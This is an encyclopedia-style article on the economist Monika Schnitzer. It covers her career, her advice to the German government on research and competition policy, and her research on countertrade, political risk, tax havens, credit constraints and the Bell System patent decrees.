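# Monika Schnitzer: career, research and economic policy advice

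## Education, professorship and advisory work before 2020

Monika Schnitzer (born 1961) is a German economist who holds the chair of comparative economics at LMU Munich. Since October 2022 she has also chaired the German Council of Economic Experts (*Sachverständigenrat*), a group of five economists who report on the economy to the federal government and the public. She is the first woman to chair it. The Council has no decision-making power, but the government must respond to its main report before parliament, which gives its chair a hearing that few academics get. Before becoming chair, she served for about twenty years on expert bodies in Berlin and Brussels, most of them concerned with competition or research policy.

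Schnitzer's research covers industrial organization, the study of how firms compete, set prices and use market power, and comparative economics, the study of how different economic systems and institutions work, including the move from planned to market economies. Much of her research deals with multinational firms, which own or control operations in more than one country. These firms usually expand through foreign direct investment (FDI), which gives a firm lasting control or influence over a business in another country.

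### Training and the Munich chair

Schnitzer received her economics degree from the University of Cologne in 1986, according to *Professor Dr Monika Schnitzer*, her page at the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences. She stayed in Cologne as a research associate and spent 1988–1989 at the London School of Economics on a German exchange scholarship. She completed her doctorate at the University of Bonn in 1991 through the European Doctoral Program, which several European universities run jointly. She then worked in Bonn's economics department, and in 1992 was a visiting scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a visiting lecturer at Boston University.

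At Bonn in 1995, Schnitzer completed her habilitation, the qualification that German universities have traditionally expected of future professors. It requires a second substantial body of research after the doctorate, which the faculty examines before granting the right to teach the subject independently. A year later she won the academy prize of the North Rhine-Westphalian Academy of Sciences for excellent scientific work, according to Academia Europaea's short 2016 biography, *Monika Schnitzer*.

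LMU hired Schnitzer as a substitute professor in 1995 and gave her the chair in comparative economics in 1996. She is now better known for her work on competition policy and patents. LMU München's *Monika Schnitzer*, her staff page, lists her fields as industrial organisation, innovation, international economics and applied microeconomics, but not comparative economics. The fields are connected because a country that gives up central planning needs competitors, lenders and often foreign owners where it had none, and specialists in industrial organisation know how to study these. Her early grants were for research of this kind. According to Leopoldina, the German Research Foundation funded her projects on German direct investment in Eastern Europe (1998–2006), corporate finance and control in transition economies (1999–2002) and multinational banks in Eastern Europe (2004–2008).

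She held visiting professorships at Stanford (2000), Yale (2004), Berkeley (2009) and Harvard (2013 and 2017). The Harvard dates are uncertain because the Council's (Sachverständigenrat) CV of her, *Lebenslauf Prof. Dr. Dr. h.c. Monika Schnitzer*, places the visits to all four universities between 2000 and 2012. In Munich she was dean of the economics faculty from 2006 to 2009 and chaired the university's research council from 2007 to 2020.

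### The Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation

From 2011 to 2019 Schnitzer was deputy chair of the Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation (EFI), which the German government set up in 2007 to advise it on research and innovation policy. EFI's annual report *Gutachten zu Forschung, Innovation und technologischer Leistungsfähigkeit Deutschlands 2016* (2016) describes the reporting procedure. Under a parliamentary resolution of 2006, the government submits a full report by independent scholars to the Bundestag every two years, and a shorter one in the years between. The government must then respond in a research report of its own, but it need not follow EFI's advice.

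In 2016 and 2018 the innovation economist Dietmar Harhoff led the commission, which had six members, all professors. All six signed the reports, so the recommendations cannot be credited to Schnitzer alone.

Year after year, EFI asked Germany to support research through the tax system. In its 2016 report, it focused on small and medium-sized firms and found that those in Germany introduced new products and processes more often than their counterparts abroad but spent little on innovation by international standards. The obstacles they reported most often were high costs and high economic risk, ahead of shortages of skilled staff and internal funds. Most of the countries in the comparison offered tax relief on top of direct grants, and in those countries the state paid for a much larger share of small firms' research than in Germany.

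EFI's *Gutachten zu Forschung, Innovation und technologischer Leistungsfähigkeit Deutschlands* (2018) addressed the concern that firms would claim such relief for research they would have done anyway. The commission responded that numerous international studies had shown the instrument to work, with particularly strong effects in small and medium-sized firms. It therefore wanted to concentrate the money on these firms, and proposed a credit on the cost of research staff that they would set against wage tax. A young company with no profits has no profit tax to reduce, but it pays wage tax for its employees every month, so the credit would reach it immediately.

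EFI also firmly opposed introducing "patent boxes" in Germany. Twelve European countries had adopted these schemes, which tax income from patents at a reduced rate. EFI objected that they reward the income from an invention but do not directly support the research. It cited evidence that patent boxes raised the number of patent applications in a country, especially for valuable patents, but reduced local innovation. The commission wanted Germany to press internationally for their abolition.

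Germany's research allowance took effect in January 2020, just after Schnitzer had left EFI. It pays a share of research wage costs, as the commission had proposed, but it is open to firms of every size and runs through income and corporation tax. Firms that owe less tax than the credit is worth receive the difference in cash, so the allowance still helps start-ups that make little or no profit. It is hard to say how much EFI contributed to its introduction, because business associations had wanted such an allowance for years and the parties that formed the government in 2018 had already promised one in their coalition agreement.

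EFI's 2016 chapter on robotics focused more on the trend in robot use than on Germany's apparent strength. German manufacturers had 152,586 industrial robots in 2014, the third-largest stock in the world, and 292 for every 10,000 employees, compared with 164 in the United States and 36 in China. But Germany's stock had grown by 7 percent in three years, while China's had more than tripled, to 145,454. German robots were also heavily concentrated in car-making, which left the country's robot manufacturers exposed to downturns in that industry.

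The commission was more worried about service robots, such as those that clean buildings or assist in surgery. At the time, they were expected to overtake industrial robots in sales between 2020 and 2025. German patents in the field had risen by 61 percent between the early 2000s and 2009–2013, compared with 123 percent in Japan, the United States, South Korea and China combined. Only one federal funding programme dealt specifically with service robots. The commission asked for an explicit national robotics strategy like those the four countries already had, with support for uses outside the car industry.

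EFI was less worried about jobs. Research on the United States had found that computers and machines replaced routine work in the middle of the wage scale, so that employment grew at the top and the bottom. In Germany, EFI saw stable mid-wage employment over the previous decades, which it attributed to the better qualifications of mid-level workers there. It therefore recommended teaching the use of robots in all apprenticeship trades and expanding training for people already in work. The German Federal Government's *Federal Report on Research and Innovation* (2016) took account of the commission's findings in general terms, but this did not amount to adopting a robotics strategy.

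Two years later the commission turned to autonomous systems, machines that use artificial intelligence to handle complex tasks in unfamiliar situations without human intervention. It concentrated on self-driving vehicles, industrial production, smart homes, and places too dangerous for people. It commissioned a survey of 37 German and 32 international experts. Nearly two thirds of them thought sensors and actuators (the parts that turn commands into movement) were well developed, but the experts rated the technologies for perceiving, learning and acting much lower. Industrial production was the only area where most of them thought systems had already reached a high degree of autonomy.

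The commission also counted papers at the leading conferences on artificial intelligence. It judged German basic research to be well placed, but between 2007–2011 and 2012–2016 the number of papers from Germany rose by under 4 percent while the world total rose by about 35 percent. The German share fell from 6.1 to 4.7 percent. The number of papers from Britain and from France each rose by more than half.

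The commission therefore called for a national strategy for artificial intelligence and a Bundestag inquiry into the questions the technology raised about ethics, data protection and competition. It wanted public funding to cover all uses of autonomous systems, because a policy focused on existing German strengths, especially cars, could hold back newer fields. It also wanted competition authorities to treat a company's data as an "essential facility" if the company used it to keep rivals out of a market. Competition law uses this term for something that rivals cannot do without and cannot reasonably build themselves, such as a rail network, and can require the owner to grant access.

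acatech's *Study for the EFI report* (2018) explains that the chapter drew on work by acatech, Germany's academy of engineering, together with a Fraunhofer institute and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. Two years earlier, EFI had noted that the center received six of the seven largest grants for robotics sub-projects since 2010. The center depends partly on such grants, so it had a stake in a report that recommended more of them, though that doesn't make the analysis wrong.

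The Bundestag responded quickly, setting up its inquiry in June 2018, and the cabinet adopted a strategy for artificial intelligence that November. Here too, the coalition parties had agreed on a plan for the technology shortly before EFI handed over its report. In the same report, EFI backed an agency for radical innovation, an idea from a 2017 dialogue between science, business and civil society. EFI argued that existing funding bodies did too little to encourage very risky projects, and that a new agency needed wide freedom from political direction in its daily work. The government founded such an agency, SPRIND, in 2019.

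### Competition policy and the case for evidence

Most of Schnitzer's other advisory posts were closer to her own field. She has sat on the economics ministry's board of academic advisors since 2001. From 2004 to 2006, and again from 2020, she belonged to the group of economists who advise the European Commission on competition policy, which covers mergers, cartels and the abuse of market power. In 2014 and 2015 she served on an expert commission on strengthening investment in Germany.

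In 2018 and 2019 she was a member of "Competition Law 4.0", a commission that the economics ministry appointed to work out how competition rules should change for the digital economy. The commission proposed, among other things, a European regulation that would forbid dominant online platforms from favouring their own services. For example, a company that runs a marketplace and also sells goods on it can push a competitor's offer down the page, where few customers will look. The European Union's Digital Markets Act of 2022 contains a similar ban for the largest platforms.

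Schnitzer was president of the Verein für Socialpolitik, the main association of economists in the German-speaking countries, in 2015 and 2016. She had been president-elect for the two years before that and, according to Leopoldina, used the time to promote evidence-based economic policy. The association made this the theme of its 2014 conference in Hamburg. In the same year she published a journal article, listed on RePEc, with the economists Bernhard Boockmann and Claudia Buch. Its title translates as "Evidence-based economic policy in Germany: deficits and potential".

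The idea is that governments should find out what effects their programmes have. A firm that receives a subsidy and then hires ten people may have been about to hire them anyway, so the new jobs are weak evidence that the subsidy worked. An evaluation has to compare the firm with similar firms that received nothing. EFI asked for much the same in 2016, when it wanted every support programme for small and medium-sized firms to be evaluated by current scientific standards. It also wanted the government to publish the results and open the data to other researchers. This matters because a ministry that commissions an evaluation and keeps the data to itself can withhold a result it dislikes.

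### Honours

Schnitzer received the Order of Merit of the Federal Republic of Germany in 2005 and the Bavarian Order of Merit in 2012. She has been a member of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities and a fellow of the European Economic Association since 2008.

Schnitzer received several honours in 2022, the year she became chair of the Council. The Verein für Socialpolitik gave her the Gustav Stolper Award, which honours economists who have used research to influence public debate about economic problems. Kiel University's faculty of economics and social sciences made her an honorary doctor, and the Leopoldina elected her to its section for economics and empirical social sciences. Bavaria awarded her a medal for special services to the state in a united Europe. In 2025 she received the Global Economy Prize, which the Kiel Institute for the World Economy awards jointly with the city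 of Kiel and the Schleswig-Holstein Chamber of Industry and Commerce.

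## Research on multinational firms, weak contracts and finance

In their research on trade and foreign investment, Schnitzer and her co-authors have studied how firms respond when they cannot rely on courts to enforce promises, a problem that textbook models of trade often leave out. A customer abroad who buys a machine on credit may refuse to pay, and a foreign government may seize a company's factory or tax away its profits. Local firms with good ideas may also be unable to borrow, because banks will not lend when they cannot count on being repaid. Schnitzer's early work with Dalia Marin, an economist who later also taught in Munich, defended a practice that most economists considered wasteful.

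### Countertrade and barter

In countertrade, a firm that exports to a country commits to buy goods from that country in return. Marin distinguished three forms in *Tying in International Trade*. In barter, the two sides exchange goods without using foreign currency. In counterpurchase, each side pays the other in money, but one contract depends on the other. In a buy-back, the supplier of a plant or machine later takes some of the goods made with it. Estimates from the 1980s put countertrade at 10 to 20 percent of world trade. It typically took place between Western firms and centrally planned or developing economies.

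In *Tying Trade Flows*, Marin and Schnitzer (1995) argued that countertrade, which links two unrelated deals, can be efficient when the parties cannot rely on each other's promises. The link can reduce moral hazard, here the temptation to break or skimp on an agreement once the other side has committed itself, and it can make a heavily indebted country creditworthy again. They were responding to the usual objection that countertrade forces firms into business they are bad at. For example, a maker of textile machines would normally do better to take cash and leave selling cloth to a cloth merchant.

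In a simplified example with invented numbers, a Western firm can build a machine for 80 that is worth 130 to a textile factory abroad. They agree on a price of 100, due in a year. No court will enforce the debt, but if the factory defaults, it loses its supply of spare parts, which costs it 70. That is less than the price, so the factory will default. The seller foresees this and refuses to give credit, so a deal that would have benefited both sides never happens.

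Now suppose the factory owes cloth instead of cash. The seller can get 100 for the cloth through its own distributors, but the factory has no customers in the West and could get only 60 for it elsewhere. The factory would gain 60 and lose 70 by withholding the cloth, so it delivers. The seller earns 20, and the factory gets a machine worth 130 for cloth it could have sold for 60.

Cash would not provide the same security, because it is worth as much to the factory as to the seller. It is also anonymous, so older creditors can claim any foreign currency that an indebted country earns, whereas the factory can reserve a particular shipment of cloth for one seller.

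The return delivery can also discourage the seller from supplying a poor machine. Suppose the Western firm could save 15 by building a shoddy one. If it had already been paid, it might do so. But if it must take its payment in cloth from that machine, and bad cloth sells for 75 instead of 100, it loses 25 to save 15. Earlier economists had made this argument for buy-backs. According to *Trade and Linked Exchange; Price Discrimination Through Transaction Bundling*, by Choi, Dassiou and Maldoom, Marin and Schnitzer extended it to all forms of countertrade. Even if the goods are unrelated to the machine, the seller risks losing a profitable purchase if the machine is poor.

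Marin and Schnitzer tested their theory on 230 countertrade contracts that firms in OECD countries signed between 1984 and 1988 with partners in developing countries and the planned economies of Eastern Europe. The sample can show whether the terms of countertrade deals vary as the theory predicts, but it contains no ordinary credit sales, so it cannot show how many of the deals would have failed in that form.

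The contracts can also be explained in other ways, some of which Marin proposed herself. In *Monopoly, tying, and reciprocity*, Marin (1991) treated countertrade as a way for poorer countries to capture some of the monopoly profits of Western sellers, who had to help market the country's exports in return for access to its market. In another paper, *Tying, Risk-Sharing, and 'Lock-In'*, she described the tie as insurance against a partner who demands better terms once the other side has made an investment it cannot undo. Choi and his co-authors later added price discrimination, since a linked purchase lets a firm charge different partners different effective prices. A single contract can have several of these motives, so evidence that fits the security argument does not rule out the others.

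In the 1990s, firms inside Russia and Ukraine began paying each other in goods on a large scale. Marin and Schnitzer, who brought together their work on barter in the 2002 book *Contracts in Trade and Transition*, saw this partly as a response to a lack of credit, since it let firms that had no cash and could not borrow keep producing. The economists Clifford Gaddy and Barry Ickes were much more critical, arguing that barter at inflated prices allowed Russian factories to hide their losses and put off reform. Barter may well have done both, since it could keep hopeless firms going as well as viable ones.

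In her other work on Eastern Europe's transition, Schnitzer studied who would own and finance the region's firms. RePEc lists her 2003 article on privatisation strategies in the region and a 2008 article with Maria Lehner on how the entry of foreign banks affects host countries.

### Political risk and the financing of foreign affiliates

In 1999, Schnitzer published a model of foreign investment under the threat of expropriation, a government's takeover of a foreign firm's property. In *Who is Afraid of Political Risk?* (2010), she and Iris Kesternich, then her doctoral student, examined how such threats affect the way a multinational finances its affiliates.

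In earlier studies of US data, one group of economists found that the affiliates of US firms carried more debt in politically risky countries, while another found that they carried less. Kesternich and Schnitzer suspected that the effect depended on the kind of political risk, and they distinguished three kinds.

| Type of risk | Examples | Predicted effect on debt | Predicted effect on the parent's ownership share |
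|---|---|---|---|
| Expropriation | Seizure or nationalisation | Falls | Falls |
| Creeping expropriation | Weak patent protection, unreliable contracts, currency controls | Falls | Falls |
| Confiscatory taxation | Discriminatory taxes, bribes, bans on sending profits home | Rises | Usually falls, but by less |

In the model, the multinational decides how much to borrow for the affiliate and how much of the affiliate to sell to outside investors. Borrowing saves tax because interest is deductible, but it also makes bankruptcy more likely, and a bankruptcy destroys part of the affiliate's returns. The 2009 discussion paper, Kesternich and Schnitzer (2009), in *Who is afraid of political risk?*, gives the amount of debt that best balances the two:

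D = (R/2) × t × [2(1 − s) + st] / (1 − s + t)²

Here R is the project's highest possible return, and every return between zero and R is equally likely. The local tax rate is t, and s is the share of the returns a bank recovers after bankruptcy. A probability π of expropriation multiplies the result by (1 − π), as does creeping expropriation that takes a share π of revenue. Confiscatory taxation instead adds π to the tax rate t.

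With a maximum return of 100, a tax rate of 30 percent and a bank that recovers half, the formula gives debt of about 27. A 20 percent chance of expropriation lowers this to about 22. A confiscatory tax of 20 percentage points raises it to about 31.

The difference comes from who bears the loss. When a government seizes an affiliate, the owner and the bank both lose their money. Banks therefore charge more interest, which makes bankruptcy more likely and debt less attractive. A confiscatory tax falls only on what remains after interest, so a firm with more debt has less profit for the government to take. All three risks reduce what the investor can expect to earn from the affiliate, but running it takes as much effort as before, so it usually makes sense to hold a smaller stake.

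Kesternich and Schnitzer tested these predictions with data from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, to which German firms must by law report their larger foreign holdings. They used almost 187,000 yearly records on affiliates in more than 140 countries between 1996 and 2006. They measured political risk with an index of twelve components, including corruption, internal conflict and government stability, and compared affiliates that the same German parent owned in different countries.

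On average, multinational firms used more debt and held smaller ownership shares in riskier countries, but the differences were small. A one-standard-deviation increase in risk, a typical difference between observations in the sample, raised debt by 2.3 percent of its average level and lowered the ownership share by 1.1 percent of its average. The effect on debt was about four fifths as large as the effect of a typical difference in tax rates.

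Debt rose with political risk up to about 0.3 on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, and then declined. About 91 percent of the affiliates were in countries below that point, which explains why the average effect was positive. The pattern fits the theory if mild political risk mostly means confiscatory taxation and severe risk mostly means expropriation.

The results for individual risks are less convincing. As predicted, a measure of broken contracts was associated with less debt, and corruption with more. But restrictions on sending profits home were also associated with less debt, although the model classes them with confiscatory taxation. Kesternich and Schnitzer suggested that the affiliates might have borrowed in Germany and that the restrictions would stop them from repaying those loans. Weak property rights were associated with more debt, even though the measure includes the risk of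 expropriation. They took this as a sign that these risks reduced profits without making bankruptcy much more likely. That is possible, but it uses the result to decide which type of risk the measure represents, so the result cannot also count as a test of the theory.

A later version of the paper, published as a chapter of Kesternich's doctoral thesis, *Theoretical and Microeconometric Perspectives on Insurance and International Economics* (2009), shows a more serious limit. When the estimates use only changes in a country's risk over time, the link with debt disappears, and the ownership share rises with risk instead of falling. The main findings therefore depend on comparisons between countries, and risky countries differ from safe ones in many ways that the index does not capture. Other studies have also found that parent companies are less likely to own an affiliate outright where corruption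 or the risk of expropriation is high, but they rely on comparisons between countries too.

### Tax havens

Multinationals also respond to ordinary taxes, often by moving profits on paper. An affiliate in a tax haven might own a patent and charge its sister company in France a high fee for using it. The fee reduces taxable profit in France and increases it in the haven, where the tax rate is low or zero.

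German firms are well suited to studying the use of tax havens because a German parent pays tax on only 5 percent of the dividends from its foreign affiliates. The tax on those affiliates' profits therefore depends mainly on foreign rates. At the time, the United States taxed foreign profits when a company brought them home, so American firms could use havens simply to postpone that tax.

Gumpert, Hines and Schnitzer (2011), in *The Use of Tax Havens in Exemption Regimes*, modelled the decision. Moving profits costs money, for lawyers and for facilities that make the internal prices look plausible, and the cost rises faster than the amount moved. A firm with profit ρ in a country with tax rate τ does best to move

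ψ = τρ / [a(1 − τ)]

to the haven, where a measures how costly shifting is for that firm. If a is 2, a firm should move 12.5 percent of its profit out of a country with a 20 percent tax rate, and about 21 percent out of one with a 30 percent rate. It opens a haven affiliate only if the tax saved exceeds the cost of setting one up. German anti-avoidance rules add to that cost, because a mere letterbox company may not qualify for the exemption.

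They used the same Bundesbank database for 2002 to 2008 and counted Switzerland, Ireland and Luxembourg among the havens. Almost half of the manufacturers' haven affiliates were in Switzerland. For each year, they recorded whether each firm owned a haven affiliate and calculated the average tax rate in the other countries where the firm operated, giving more weight to larger economies.

A simple comparison of foreign tax rates and haven ownership could mislead, because each may affect the other. A firm with a haven affiliate may invest in high-tax countries that it would otherwise avoid, and it may also expand into low-tax ones. The three economists therefore used the average foreign tax rate of other firms in the same industry to predict each firm's own rate. Competitors tend to invest in similar places for similar reasons, but their choice of countries should not depend on whether any one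 firm owns a haven affiliate. The economists also compared each firm with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between firms, such as their general willingness to avoid tax.

*Multinational Firms and Tax Havens* (Gumpert, Hines and Schnitzer, 2016) found that German manufacturers were 2.3 percent more likely to own a tax haven affiliate when the foreign tax rate they faced was one percentage point higher. Earlier research had found the opposite pattern among American firms, which were more likely to use havens if they faced lower foreign taxes. This may be because American firms had an incentive to postpone US tax, which was highest on profits that had been taxed little abroad.

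Only 20.4 percent of German multinationals had a tax haven affiliate, which suggests that shifting profits is difficult or expensive for most of them. The link between foreign taxes and haven affiliates was weaker for service firms. These firms spend less on research than manufacturers and probably own fewer patents, whose prices are hard for tax offices to check. Some also have ordinary customers in havens such as Switzerland and Luxembourg.

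The estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the method. In the 2011 version, comparing each manufacturer with itself over time gave an increase of 0.2 percentage points for each point of foreign tax. Adding the competitors' tax rates raised the estimate to 3.9 points, with a standard error of 2.3, so it was only weakly distinguishable from zero. The direction was the same in every estimate for manufacturers, so it deserves more confidence than any one figure.

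Whether a firm owns a haven affiliate is also a poor guide to how much profit it moves there. Since 2016 large multinationals have had to report their profits to tax authorities country by country, and these reports give a better idea. German multinationals report only about 9 percent of their profits in havens, and about 40 percent of that appears to be there for tax reasons. This costs Germany roughly €1.6 billion a year in revenue. Estimates that include firms outside the reporting rules put the loss from shifting to havens at €5.7 billion.

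### Credit and innovation in poorer countries

In *Financial constraints and innovation* (2010), Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Schnitzer turned to local firms that lack the funds of a multinational. They asked why large income gaps between countries persist despite globalisation. In principle, firms in poorer countries should be able to catch up by adopting technology from elsewhere. But new products and processes cost money long before they earn any, and a firm that cannot borrow has to pay for them out of its own funds.

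The problem becomes worse if the firm also wants to export. Innovation and exporting normally support each other, because a better product sells more easily abroad and a larger market makes it more worthwhile to develop one. In another example with invented numbers, developing a product costs 70, entering a foreign market costs 60, and the firm has 100. It can do both with a loan of 30, but without the loan it has to choose. In the 2010 version of the paper, Gorodnichenko and Schnitzer showed that tight credit can turn the two activities from complements into substitutes, which amplifies the damage.

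They used surveys that asked managers of firms in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union about innovations and access to finance. Comparing the answers is not enough to establish a cause. Firms with ambitious projects need more money and may complain more about banks, which would make credit problems look harmless or even helpful. But successful innovators may find it easier to borrow, which would exaggerate the harm from credit problems.

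Gorodnichenko and Schnitzer therefore looked for shocks to a firm's internal funds that were unrelated to its plans to innovate. If a customer fails to pay a large bill, for example, the firm becomes more dependent on outside finance whether or not it was planning a new product. If firms then innovate less, lack of money is the likely reason. The published version, *Financial constraints and innovation* (2013), reports unambiguous evidence that financial constraints hold back innovation in domestically owned firms. Foreign-owned firms can often get money from their parent company, so a weak local banking system matters less to them.

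This method works only if the shocks affect innovation solely through the firm's finances. But an unpaid bill may also mean that a customer is in trouble and will order less in future, which could be reason enough to drop a new product. The behaviour of individual firms is also limited evidence about the income of whole countries, which depends on education, infrastructure and government too.

Later research on Russia supports a narrower version of the main finding. In *The Limits of Lending?* (2020), Çağatay Bircan and Ralph De Haas found that access to bank credit helped Russian firms adopt products and processes that were new to them but already existed elsewhere. They found no evidence that it led firms to do more research of their own. Better banking may therefore help poorer countries catch up with existing technology but do little to advance it.

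Credit also matters in rich countries. In a study of German firms with Claudia Buch, Kesternich and Alexander Lipponer, Schnitzer found that financial constraints made parent companies less likely to invest abroad, but had less influence on how much their foreign affiliates sold. The effect on the decision to invest was strongest among larger firms, because few small firms were considering a foreign affiliate.

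## Research on competition, patents and innovation

A firm with enough money may still be unable to innovate if it needs technology that a dominant company owns. Schnitzer has studied this problem mainly with Martin Watzinger, an economist who was then at LMU and later moved to Münster. Much of their evidence comes from AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, which the US government sued in 1949 and 1974. The first case forced AT&T to license its patents for free, and the second led to the company's breakup.

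### The 1956 consent decree

In the 1950s AT&T and its subsidiaries, together known as the Bell System, ran most of the American telephone network. Its operating companies controlled 98 percent of long-distance facilities and 85 percent of local ones. They bought their equipment from another subsidiary, Western Electric, which had more than 90 percent of the equipment market. Bell Labs did the group's research and produced inventions including the transistor and the solar cell.

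In its 1949 suit, the government accused Bell of shutting other manufacturers out of the equipment market by signing exclusive supply contracts and refusing to license its patents. It wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing firms. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against this. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court makes binding. Bell kept Western Electric but had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. It also had to accept compulsory licensing, a legal duty to let others use its patents, and could not charge for any existing patents. A congressional committee later called the decree "devoid of merit".

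*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2017), which Schnitzer wrote with Watzinger, Fackler and a third co-author, uses the Bell decree to test whether a dominant firm's patents hold back follow-on innovation, meaning new inventions that build on an earlier one. The decree freed 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all US patents then in force. Antitrust authorities usually combine compulsory licensing with changes to a company's structure, but the decree left Bell intact, so the economists could study the effect of licensing separately. About 58 percent of the patents had their main use outside telecommunications, in industries where Bell was not active, which let them compare markets that Bell controlled with markets that it did not.

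Schnitzer and her co-authors measured follow-on innovation by counting how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. An inventor who builds on a patent has to cite it even if it is free to use. Bell might have changed its patenting once the antitrust suit began, so they used only the 4,731 patents published before 1949. For 4,533 of these they found a total of 70,180 control patents from other companies. Each control patent had the same publication year, technology class and number of earlier citations as a Bell patent.

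To take an invented example, suppose 100 Bell patents receive 20 citations a year before the decree and 18 a year afterwards, while citations to 100 similar patents from other companies fall from 20 to 15 because patents attract fewer citations as they age. Without the decree, citations to Bell's patents would presumably have fallen to 15 as well. The decree therefore added 3 citations a year, an increase of 20 percent, even though the total fell. The method works only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same path. Nobody can observe that, but in the real data the two groups did move together from 1949 to 1954.

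Between 1955 and 1960, other companies cited every 100 Bell patents about 13.5 times a year, 17 percent more than the 11.5 expected without the decree. The standard error implies a range of roughly 7 to 28 percent for this increase. The rise began a year before the decree, probably because Bell had proposed compulsory licensing in 1954 and companies expected it. It ended around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. The control patents were just as old, so by then many of them were free to use too.

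Most of the increase came from newcomers. Watzinger and colleagues classed companies and individual inventors as young and small if they had first applied for a patent less than ten years before and had held fewer than ten patents in 1949. This group's citations rose by 32 percent, while everyone else's rose by a statistically insignificant 6 percent. Before the decree, Bell had charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of the sales price. Companies that offered their own patents in exchange paid less, but start-ups had few to offer.

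A boom in the technologies where Bell was strong could have produced the same pattern. To check this, the economists looked at General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT, which already had patent agreements with Bell and so gained nothing from the decree. A boom should have led these companies to cite Bell's patents more often too, but they did not.

The 17 percent figure comes from the working paper. In the journal version, also called *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) concluded that the decree led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. According to the American Economic Association's short summary of that article, *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), citations to the two groups of patents diverged in 1956, and the additional patents were worth up to $5.8 billion. That upper limit assumes that none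 of these inventions would have existed without the decree. In *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021) repeated the estimate without the transistor patents and with 1956 as the starting year. Their figures again imply an increase of about 17 percent.

The evidence for a lasting effect comes from a broader count of all new patents by other companies. In narrow fields that contained a free Bell patent, patent applications rose by about 25 percent in the second half of the 1950s relative to similar fields without one, and the gap kept growing after Bell's patents expired. But the gap had started to open in 1953, before anyone knew the terms of the decree and shortly after Bell began licensing the transistor. The increase remains when the economists leave out computer patents, but the decree probably didn't cause all of it.

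### Why telecommunications did not benefit

The government had brought the case to open up the telephone equipment market, yet almost none of the additional citations came from telephone equipment patents. Watzinger and colleagues attributed this to Bell's control over the customers. A rival could now use Bell's technology for free to build telephones, but Bell's operating companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones from other makers. In other industries, a start-up that used a Bell patent could sell to anyone.

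This explanation assumes that free patents would otherwise have helped telephone makers as much as firms in other industries. Telecommunications might instead have had fewer good ideas left to develop. The economists found no sign that Bell's own patenting in the field was slowing, which makes a shortage of ideas less likely. However, a monopolist with its own laboratory and a guaranteed market could have kept patenting where an outsider saw little to gain.

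Citations are also an imperfect measure. Patent examiners add some of them, and many useful improvements are never patented. A company that had been using Bell's ideas quietly may have cited them more openly once they were free to use. Citations also do not show whether customers got better or cheaper products.

The larger gap in the evidence concerns the incentive to invent. A government that makes existing patents free to use gets the benefit at once, but companies that expect the same treatment may do less research. Bell patented only slightly less than the economists would have expected without the decree, and it moved its research towards telecommunications. But Bell was a regulated monopoly that could recover its costs through telephone charges, and it could still demand reasonable royalties on new patents. A company without these advantages might well have cut back its research.

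Studies of other patents have produced very different results. Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman found that follow-on citations rose by 50 percent when US courts struck down a patent. Companies usually go to court only over patents that stand in their way, so this figure probably overstates the effect of an ordinary patent. Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams found that patents on human genes had no effect on later research. The Bell result lies between the two and is similar to estimates from chemistry and biotechnology. The Bell result is good evidence that patents can block small firms, but the size of the effect varies between industries.

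### Licensing the transistor

In 1952, four years before the decree, Bell began to license its patents on the transistor, its most important invention, to any company that paid a $25,000 advance on royalties. It also held a nine-day symposium where its engineers explained how to make transistors. Bell may have wanted to appease the government while the antitrust case was running, and some of its engineers also hoped to learn from what other companies did with the device.

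In a 2022 study in the *Journal of Industrial Economics*, Nagler and colleagues used much the same method as the work on the decree. They matched 72 transistor-related patents with similar patents from other companies and found that licensing increased citations by about 135 percent. The effect was strong both within and outside the patents' own fields of technology. One would expect this of a general purpose technology, an invention such as the steam engine that many industries can use and improve.

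Companies that attended the symposia increased their citations, relative to their usual level, far more than other companies. But Bell had invited some of them and the rest had chosen to come, so they were probably already the most interested firms. About two thirds of the additional citations came from companies that had not attended. Citations did not rise further when the 1956 decree cut the royalties to zero. Access to the technology, and perhaps the training, therefore seems to have mattered more than the royalties.

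The evidence for an increase is much stronger than the evidence that it was 135 percent. No other patent of the time was really comparable to the transistor, and the control group includes an RCA patent on television and one on spark plugs. In the 2017 working paper, a broader selection of 204 patents gave an increase of only 52 percent. The three economists therefore also compared how often different industries cited the same transistor patents. Citations from outside telecommunications rose sharply after 1952, while those from within it hardly changed. This comparison does not require an equivalent invention, but it relies on the earlier finding that Bell kept rivals out of telecommunications. Licensing may also have brought forward inventions that would have come later anyway.

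### The break-up of AT&T

By the 1970s competitors were complaining that Bell would not connect their equipment or their long-distance services to its local networks. The government sued again in 1974. Under a settlement that took effect in January 1984, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional firms. The new firms had to give all long-distance providers equal access to their networks and could not manufacture equipment themselves. They soon began to buy more equipment from other manufacturers, and Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986.

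In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022), Watzinger and Schnitzer asked whether the break-up achieved what free patents had not. They identified 232 narrow technology fields in which Bell had received at least five patents in the decade before the lawsuit. They compared patenting by American inventors in these fields with patenting in closely related fields where Bell had been less active or absent.

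From 1982 to 1990, patenting in Bell's fields was 19 percent higher than the comparison would predict (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 31 percent), or 1,065 additional patents a year. Research spending in the telecommunications industry also rose, so the increase did not come only from companies patenting more of their existing work. About 63 percent of the increase in patenting came from firms that already held patents. Unlike the 1956 decree, which mainly helped newcomers, the break-up seems to have helped companies that had the necessary skills but could not reach customers.

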